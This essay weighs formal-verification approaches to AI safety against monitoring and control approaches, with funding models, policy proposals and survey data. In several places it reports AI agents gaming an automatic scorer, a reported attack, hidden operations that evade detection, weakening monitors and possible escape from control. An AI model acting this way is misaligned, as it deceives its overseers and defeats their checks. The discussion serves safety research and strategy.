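Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, doubts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that people will get many more chances to learn from visible failures. She feels that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to AI taking over. She thinks that within another six months the leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

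The comparison with a takeover and the six-month forecast are both personal impressions. One commenter asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on isolated machines, which would have been a much simpler defence than any monitor. But Cotra is right that the July agents concentrated on fooling an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Developers cannot learn from failures they never see, so Plan B will work least well with systems that are good at concealment.

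### Slowing down or stopping

Politicians could give developers more time to find and correct such faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, objected that a slower route to superintelligence still leads to superintelligence. His organisation wants governments to ban superintelligence but allow other AI development. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation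 with similar aims.

Miotti explained in Persuasion how a ban on building superintelligence could work. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, and most of the leading designs come from the American firm Nvidia. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. A coalition of countries could therefore detect an attempt to build superintelligence and respond with export controls or sanctions. He warns that this will become harder within a few years if better algorithms and chips reduce the resources needed.

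He compares the task to the control of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because several countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the controls, and a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster. The law would also need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built one. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but would restrict some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one that used little computing power.

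Neither a slowdown nor a ban settles what people should build afterwards. Carlsmith calls a global pause a "waystation", a milestone that is useful if the route from there is much easier. MIRI's leaders, who want a halt, hope that people with enhanced intelligence could then solve the technical problem. Carlsmith doubts that relying on enhanced people would automatically be safe. People trust one another partly because nobody has the power to overrule everyone else, and enhanced people might gain that power.

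This objection is more serious for those who want to slow down than for those who want to stop. Supporters of a slowdown assume that developers will know how to build superintelligence safely by the time they reach it, and Amodei's three steps do not provide that knowledge. Miotti can answer that a ban should last until somebody has it. He adds that even if a scientist found a solution tomorrow, a ban would still be needed to stop others from building superintelligence without it.

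A pause would help both plans, but it would help Plan A more. Theorists can keep working without more capable models. Experimenters could study existing models much more thoroughly, which would be valuable because companies now replace them so quickly, but they could not observe problems that appear only in more capable models.

### From today's models to much stronger ones

Liron Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, thinks studying current models will prove useless. He complains that most safety research is a kind of psychoanalysis, in which companies put their AI through invented scenarios and write down its personality traits. He compares AIs to computers, whose engineers once had to think about the electrical behaviour of the parts to predict what a machine would do. Modern parts are so reliable that nobody does this any more. In his view, today's AIs are still primitive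 enough for their quirks to affect what they do. A mature superintelligence would be extremely good at steering the world towards certain outcomes, and nobody could predict its behaviour from the quirks of earlier AIs.

Shapira is probably right that many findings about current models will not last. The exact prompts that confuse a model in 2026, for example, are unlikely to help anyone understand a superintelligence. But people can predict what a modern computer will do by reading its program, without studying its transistors. A superintelligence would likewise have some goals and not others, and if developers still make AI by training neural networks, the training will largely determine which goals it has. Research into how training produces goals could therefore remain relevant to superintelligence.

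One of Shapira's readers made a stronger version of the argument. If a very capable AI is a general problem-solver that can serve any goal, then a safe version might differ from a dangerous one by only a few bits. A long record of good behaviour would offer little reassurance if such a small change could make the AI dangerous.

Defenders of Plan B do not usually claim that present methods would control a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who questioned Yudkowsky about his strategy in 2013, prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" because "plan" suggests that people will fail unless they achieve several difficult things. Karnofsky, who is married to a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people have a reasonable chance of success even without much further progress. He thinks measures such as alignment research, safety standards, careful AI companies and better information security would each improve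 that chance, even if the others were neglected.

The methods then only have to work for the first AIs of roughly human ability, which can help with the next ones. Karnofsky's hope for these early systems depends on training them accurately enough that they can hardly ever score well by deceiving their supervisors. They may then learn to do what their supervisors intend. This is plausible, but OpenAI's training in 2026 did not meet the condition because it rewarded models for cheating.

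Carlsmith describes the same gradual approach in terms of a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its "safety range", which extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier within its safety range. Safety research extends the range, and good tests show where it ends. The developer must also be willing to stop there, so Carlsmith counts restraint as part of the solution. On this view, nobody needs a method today that works for every future AI, as long as each new method is ready before the model that requires it. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he criticises approaches that offer nothing if it is.

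This answers Shapira only if capability grows in steps small enough for safety methods to keep up. The evidence on that is mixed. The agents' repairs carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but these were still small models, and researchers already knew how to measure the failures. But monitoring became substantially less effective between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two successive leading models from OpenAI. OpenAI noticed the decline because it was measuring how well monitoring worked, as Carlsmith would recommend, but it released Astra anyway.

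At some point an AI may be able to escape human control permanently if it tries, and how it will behave then is especially hard to test in advance. Every earlier model will have lacked that opportunity, and a fake one set up by testers may not fool a model capable of using a real one. Developers could collect thousands of good test results before that point and still have to rely on an argument that the next model will behave the same way.

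## How to divide effort between the two plans

Donors, governments and researchers have to choose what to work on long before anyone knows how such a model will behave. Nobody has good estimates of either plan's chances of success, so the numbers in any comparison are only illustrative. They are still useful for working out which disagreements change the answer.

### Comparing expected value

Fox and Sotala offered a comparison of this kind in 2013. If Plan A had only a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, they would prefer a strategy that promised only 40 per cent safety but had a 40 per cent chance of achieving it. Suppose "40 per cent safety" means that the safeguards, once they exist, have a 40 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. The overall chances of a good outcome are then

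Plan A: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

Plan B: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

Yudkowsky rejected the second line because he thought no heuristic safeguard could work. If *c* is the probability that he is wrong, Plan B is worth 0.16*c* and beats Plan A only if *c* is above 0.10/0.16, or 0.625. Fox and Sotala's own correction for overconfidence turns 99 per cent into 70. If we apply it to the claim that heuristic safety will fail, *c* is 0.30 and Plan B is worth 0.048, less than Plan A's 0.10.

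Their preference for Plan B therefore depends on the argument about the race. Suppose theorists would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding with unlimited time, and have a one in five chance of finishing before someone else builds a dangerous AI. Plan A is then worth 0.02, and Plan B is worth more whenever *c* is above 0.125. Someone who puts *c* at 0.30 should now prefer Plan B, which is worth more than twice as much as Plan A.

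The value of *c* also depends on which AI the safeguards have to control. A cautious person might put it at 0.8 for systems of roughly human ability and at 0.05 for a superintelligence. For that person, Plan B is the better choice at first but a poor one later, unless the early systems help people find something better.

### Diminishing returns and thresholds

Nobody has to give everything to one plan. Research usually has diminishing returns, because the first people to enter a field take the most promising problems. A simple way to represent this is to assume that a plan needs four times the effort to double its chance of success. If Plan A receives a share *x* of the total effort, the chances of success are

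*P*<sub>A</sub> = 0.10√*x* and *P*<sub>B</sub> = 0.16√(1 − *x*).

If the plans succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough, the total chance of success is

*P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>,

where the last term avoids counting the cases in which both succeed twice.

The best share of effort for Plan A is about a quarter. Plan A then has a 0.05 chance of success and Plan B a 0.139 chance, for a combined chance of about 0.18, compared with 0.16 if all the effort goes to Plan B. Any share for Plan A between 10 and 40 per cent gives nearly the same result, and the first 5 per cent brings about two-thirds of the gain.

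The doubts about heuristic safety and about the race have a much larger effect on the best share:

| Chance that heuristic safety can work (*c*) | Chance that Plan A is ready in time | Best share for Plan A | Total chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.08 |

The shares move so much because the best ratio between them depends roughly on the square of the ratio between the plans' prospects. So if two people's estimates of the chance that Plan A will be ready differ by a factor of five, the budgets they would give it may differ by a factor of more than twenty.

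The square root also favours splitting, because it makes the first pound given to any plan extremely productive. But some research achieves nothing until its funding reaches a threshold, as half a proof guarantees nothing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes both a square-root valuation and a funding threshold in its model of how an AI company should divide its computing power between safety, new capabilities and customers.

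Suppose Plan A has its 0.10 chance only if it receives at least 90 per cent of all effort. If Plan A receives exactly 90 per cent, Plan B's chance falls to 0.051 and the total is 0.146, which is less than the 0.16 from giving Plan B everything. Giving Plan A a quarter of the effort is worse, because Plan A then has no chance and the total falls to 0.139. All the effort should therefore go to Plan B. If Plan A needed only half of all effort, however, giving it that half would raise the total to about 0.20. Someone who believes in a threshold should give Plan A either enough effort to reach it or none.

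The one exception is a small investment that can show where the threshold is. Suppose Plan A probably needs 90 per cent of the budget but has a one in five chance of needing only 30 per cent, and researchers can find out which by spending 5 per cent. If 30 per cent is enough, they raise Plan A's share to that level and have a total chance of success of 0.22. If it isn't, they give the remaining 95 per cent to Plan B and have a 0.156 chance. The average is about 0.169, so the study is worth its cost. Dewey's case for continuing some of MIRI's research was partly of this kind.

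Different parts of Plan A have different returns. A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even if nothing else is ever verified, so small grants for verified software make sense. A theory of reliable agents is closer to the threshold case, since a partial theory cannot certify AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) treated developing specialised AI for its gatekeeper the same way, and planned one award to a single major research effort. Concentrating funding like this makes everything depend on one judgement. When ARIA changed its mind about the need for specialised AI, it dropped the whole award.

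### When both plans fail for the same reason

These totals assume the plans fail independently. In the extreme case, Plan A might succeed only where Plan B would have succeeded anyway, for example because both need companies willing to accept delays. Giving a quarter of the effort to Plan A would then give a total of only 0.139, all of it from Plan B, which is worse than 0.16. That split stops being an improvement if Plan B would also succeed in about 57 per cent or more of the cases where Plan A does.

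Correlation within Plan B has the opposite effect, because it makes an unrelated approach more valuable. Suppose the existing safeguards fail in 20 per cent of possible situations. One new technique fails in only 10 per cent, but always in situations where the existing safeguards fail too, so adding it reduces the joint failure rate to 10 per cent. Another fails in 40 per cent of situations, but independently of the rest, so adding it reduces the joint failure rate to 8 per cent, which makes it the better addition even though it is much worse by itself.

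In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such differences among seven ways of training or altering AI. They asked whether each would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The cheap methods that fit easily into current practice shared almost all their weaknesses. These methods include training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. Bengio's Scientist AI had a very different pattern. Its only clear weakness was that it will probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers will be tempted to use something else.

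This supports giving some money to designs that start from safety, but the analysis is exploratory and rests on the two authors' judgement. It also compares methods tried at scale with a design that exists mostly on paper, and untried designs tend to have fewer known faults. Dung and Mai also found a promising combination within Plan B: debate and direct changes to a model's internal states. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Changing a model's internal states may protect against several weaknesses of debate, such as collusion between the AIs. If the two methods are compatible, together they would cover nearly all seven conditions. Plan A's advantage as a source of variety is smaller if Plan B can become more varied itself.

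### What diversification is for

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, made the best-known case for supporting several approaches at once. Nobody knows what future AI will look like, so she wanted different teams to start from different assumptions. Experiments on present systems will teach researchers a great deal about advanced AI if it resembles those systems, but otherwise they will need theories derived from first principles. She valued MIRI's controversial research because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also suggested that grant-makers could choose by lottery among proposals of sufficient quality, so that their own opinions wouldn't narrow the field.

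Investors diversify to reduce variance, meaning how widely their results might differ from the average, and many will accept a lower average return in exchange. The comparison with a portfolio is misleading here, because someone who wants humanity to survive has no reason to make that exchange. If one allocation gives a 16 per cent chance of survival and a more diversified one gives 15 per cent, the diversified one is worse. Fox and Sotala's advice not to put all our eggs in one basket is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that working on a second plan raises the overall chance of survival.

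Dividing effort can make sense because returns may diminish, people have different skills, and research on a neglected approach may show that it is better or worse than everyone thought. Krakovna's argument works if we understand it this way, since the first team to explore an assumption will usually learn more than the twentieth. But if an assumption has only a 1 per cent chance of being true, even excellent research based on it will probably be useless, even if nobody else is doing it.

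Another reason is that a plan becomes less likely to succeed as the number of things that must go right increases. A plan with eight independent conditions, each 90 per cent likely to hold, has only a 43 per cent chance of success. Plan A needs every step from the specification to the installed system to work, and the gradual form of Plan B needs a method ready for each new model, so a single failure can defeat either.

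A set of measures is more robust if each depends on a different condition. If three measures each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being sufficient, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one is. The labels "Plan A" and "Plan B" are a poor guide to whether measures depend on different conditions. A verified firewall and an AI monitor belong to different plans, but neither helps if a company refuses to install it. A law requiring both would address that problem, but not a flaw in the firewall's specification.

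### Too early and too late

Critics of Plan A used to complain that it had started too early, before the main worry became that the race would make it finish too late. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this by telephone and email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, thought the Singularity Institute's work was valuable, while Karnofsky compared it to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Karnofsky expected people to have much better tools for thinking about AGI long before anyone could build one. He thought that one such tool, a specialised AI that was superhuman at philosophy, could quickly reproduce everything the institute had done. Dario Amodei, who took part in the call, doubted that the institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply at all to what happened.

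Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10 per cent or more. He compared his position to having a terminal disease, where starting to look for a cure at a bad time is better than doing nothing. Karnofsky found the estimate reasonable but did not think it was the main issue. He thought that even if AGI came within 20 years, many revolutionary narrow AIs would come first.

The best argument for starting early is that theoretical work is often serial. Each result depends on the one before, so hiring more people later cannot make up for lost time. But the better the later tools are, the less time an early start saves. Suppose a theory needs 30 years of serial work, and AI tools will make that work ten times faster starting ten years from now. Theorists who start now will finish in 12 years, and those who wait will finish in 13. Ten years of early work then saves only one year, which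 supports Karnofsky unless dangerous AI arrives during that year.

Events since 2011 partly support both men's views. AI can now write formal proofs in days when people expected them to take years, so anyone who had spent the 2010s writing such proofs by hand would have gained little. But nobody has yet used AI to produce a satisfactory specification of safety or a theory of reliable agents.

Karnofsky wrongly expected advanced AI to be like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn answered that anyone could make such a system act by connecting it to a simple program that repeatedly prompts it for instructions and carries them out. Companies now use similar loops to turn language models into agents.

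If dangerous AI is only a few years away, the objection that Plan A is too early no longer applies, but little time is left for work that must be done in sequence. MIRI's leaders gave up on their theory for this reason. A short timeline favours the parts of Plan A that are quick or that AI can speed up, such as verifying the software around a model. It also favours experiments, by Krakovna's reasoning, because an AI built in three years will probably resemble present models more than one built in thirty.

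A pause would reverse some of this. In the example with full confidence in heuristic safety, Plan A's best share of effort would rise from about 1 per cent to about 16 per cent if a pause raised the chance that Plan A is ready in time from one in five to four in five. Campaigners for a pause and theorists of safe AI therefore make each other's work more valuable, even though they may compete for the same donors.

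### Skills, neglect and mutual help

The best division for the whole field is a poor guide to what any one person should do. A logician might produce four useful results a year for Plan A or one for Plan B, while an engineer might produce one for Plan A or five for Plan B. Together they would produce 2.5 results for Plan A and three for Plan B if both split their time equally, but four and five if they specialised. Similarly, a small donor who thinks the field spends too little on one plan should give everything to that plan.

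Fox and Sotala applied the same reasoning to organisations when they divided the work between the builders of AI and the institute. They added that the institute should share its theoretical insights with the builders and persuade them to take safety seriously. This division still makes sense, because AI companies have the newest models, the computing power and the records of what their agents do. Outsiders are at much less of a disadvantage in theory, writing specifications and verifying open software.

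Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of the work themselves. Dung and Mai point out that training on human ratings makes a model more useful and less likely to embarrass its maker, so companies would pay for it even if they didn't fear a catastrophe. Companies are much less likely to pay for a safe design that performs worse than a competitor's product. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects would be better placed to develop such designs.

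Neglect by itself is a weaker reason to fund something. If Plan A currently receives 1 per cent of all effort, then in the square-root example with no race, a little more effort does about five times as much good in Plan A as in Plan B. If Plan A has only a one in five chance of being ready in time, the extra effort does about as much good in either plan. A field may also be small because capable people have examined it and left. And research can be very hard for someone with no colleagues, so the fifth person in a field may achieve more than the first.

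The two plans also help each other. Plan A's theorists can define exactly what a safeguard should prevent, and a verified boundary gives an AI monitor a smaller area to watch. Plan B's tests can reveal a false assumption in a proof, and its training methods can make the AI assistants that write specifications more reliable. Exact and learned rules can also overlap. In Krakovna's example, designers might write an explicit requirement for breathable air and also train the system to avoid harm in general, which should include air pollution. If the training fails to convey that pollution is harmful, the explicit requirement still applies.

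Work that helps both plans makes the choice between them easier. Suppose 20 per cent of all effort helps both plans equally, 5 per cent goes only to Plan A and 75 per cent goes only to Plan B. Plan A then benefits from 25 per cent of all effort and Plan B from 95 per cent. In the first square-root example, the total chance of success rises from 0.18 to about 0.20. Verified sandboxes and better ways to test specifications are good candidates for this shared work.

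### How experts rank the options

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI safety and security. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of relevant publications, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated only areas in which they had some expertise. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they used the same scale to rate whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give a score of up to 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

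| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI designs | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| Decision theory | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
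| Theory of agents that are part of their world | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| Training on AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |

The respondents clearly preferred tests and monitoring to theory. But training on AI feedback, a common practical method in Plan B, came below every Plan A area in the table. The exact order is unreliable because only three people rated the importance of the top area, while 11 rated formal verification.

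O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of two years and $10 million puts long-term research at a disadvantage. They also collected the answers before AI systems could write very large proofs. Formal verification lost more marks for tractability than for importance, so making proofs easier to produce could raise its ranking considerably. If its tractability score rose from 3.09 to 4 and its importance score stayed the same, it would move from 54th to about 26th place.

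Experts disagreed more about verifiable designs than about any other area. The variance of their ratings (the average squared distance from the mean) was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with about 0.5 on both for monitoring agents. The experts are probably working from different assumptions, so a funder would learn more by hearing both sides than by relying on the average rating.

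Controlling access to AI systems had the largest gap between importance (rated 4.75) and tractability (2.75). O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for such security work. Verified software could contribute to these programmes, so the survey's low rating for verifying AI systems is not a reason to neglect verifying the computers around those systems.

### Where the money and people go

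Much more money is becoming available for AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's figures are $60 million and $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and expects to give $250 million in 2026, with a staff of two for this work. If people who can do or judge the research are now scarcer than money, a funder can give more to Plan A without taking much from Plan B, as long as Plan A does not hire people away from Plan B.

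None of these totals separates the two plans, but some smaller figures roughly indicate the balance. According to an analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki, 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy recorded in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That year may have been unusual, because O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million in Open Philanthropy grants for a single programme of tests for AI agents.

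Plan A has done better in Britain. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million international fund for alignment research, which has made its first 60 grants. ARIA announced more than twice as much for its gatekeeper programme alone, though it has since redirected much of that money to cybersecurity. The OpenAI Foundation also seemed interested in formal methods, since it was advertising for a programme director in September 2026. Manifund reports that the foundation later removed the advertisement, perhaps because it had filled the post or changed its plans.

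The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate for other AI safety work is especially uncertain. The count included 25 staff at one reader's research centre, but that reader thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a language model that classified them by title and abstract. It assigned 657 to interpretability, 457 to alignment training and only 27, about 1 per cent, to agent foundations. That share is a poor measure of the effort going to Plan A, because many theorists publish elsewhere and the classification had no category for formal verification. The model also found only nine papers on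 AI control, a prominent part of Plan B.

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between complete understanding and practical results. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes how some now apply simple tools, such as probes, directly to safety problems instead of trying to work out everything a network does. Their results may help show whether partial understanding is enough, which is also a central question for Plan B.

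### Evidence that should change the division

On present evidence, it seems reasonable to give Plan B most of the effort and Plan A something like a tenth. This share is between the 5 and 24 per cent in the examples, and the total changes little if the best share is somewhat higher or lower. Most of Plan A's share should go to verified containment and to methods for writing and testing specifications, with a few long grants for theorists who would be less useful elsewhere. A funder who is certain that heuristic safety cannot work, or that Plan A cannot be ready, will want a very different division.

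New evidence about *c* should move both of them. Suppose someone starts with *c* at 0.5 and then sees three independent failures, each twice as likely if heuristic safety cannot work as if it can. The odds that it can work fall from 1:1 to 1:8, so *c* becomes about 0.11. Plan A becomes the better single choice once *c* is below 0.125, even if it has only a one in five chance of being ready. But several failures at one company in one summer are not independent, so they should lower *c* by less.

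Testing monitors with deliberate sabotage gives better evidence about Plan B than counting incidents does. If testers tell a strong model to evade five different monitors, and the attempts that defeat one monitor usually defeat the other four, Plan B is weaker than it looks and unrelated methods deserve more money. If the monitors miss different attempts, and this remains true with each new generation of models, the case for Plan B improves. It also improves if repairs to a model's behaviour survive long further training on other tasks.

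Funders would learn little about Plan A from another enormous mathematical proof, because AI has already written one. They would learn much more from a proof about a working drone or power grid if the equipment then stayed within its proved limits for several years, or from a verified sandbox that strong AI agents tried and failed to escape.

Funders could also test specifications directly. They might give five teams the same plain-language description of a safety requirement, ask each to turn it into a formal specification, and then have AI search for actions that some of the specifications permit and others forbid. If the specifications mostly agree, and outside critics find few omissions common to all five, Plan A deserves a larger share of the effort for that kind of task. If every team leaves out something important, making proofs easier to produce will not help much. The test would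 cost little compared with what funders expect to spend in 2026, and it would address the part of Plan A that people know least about.
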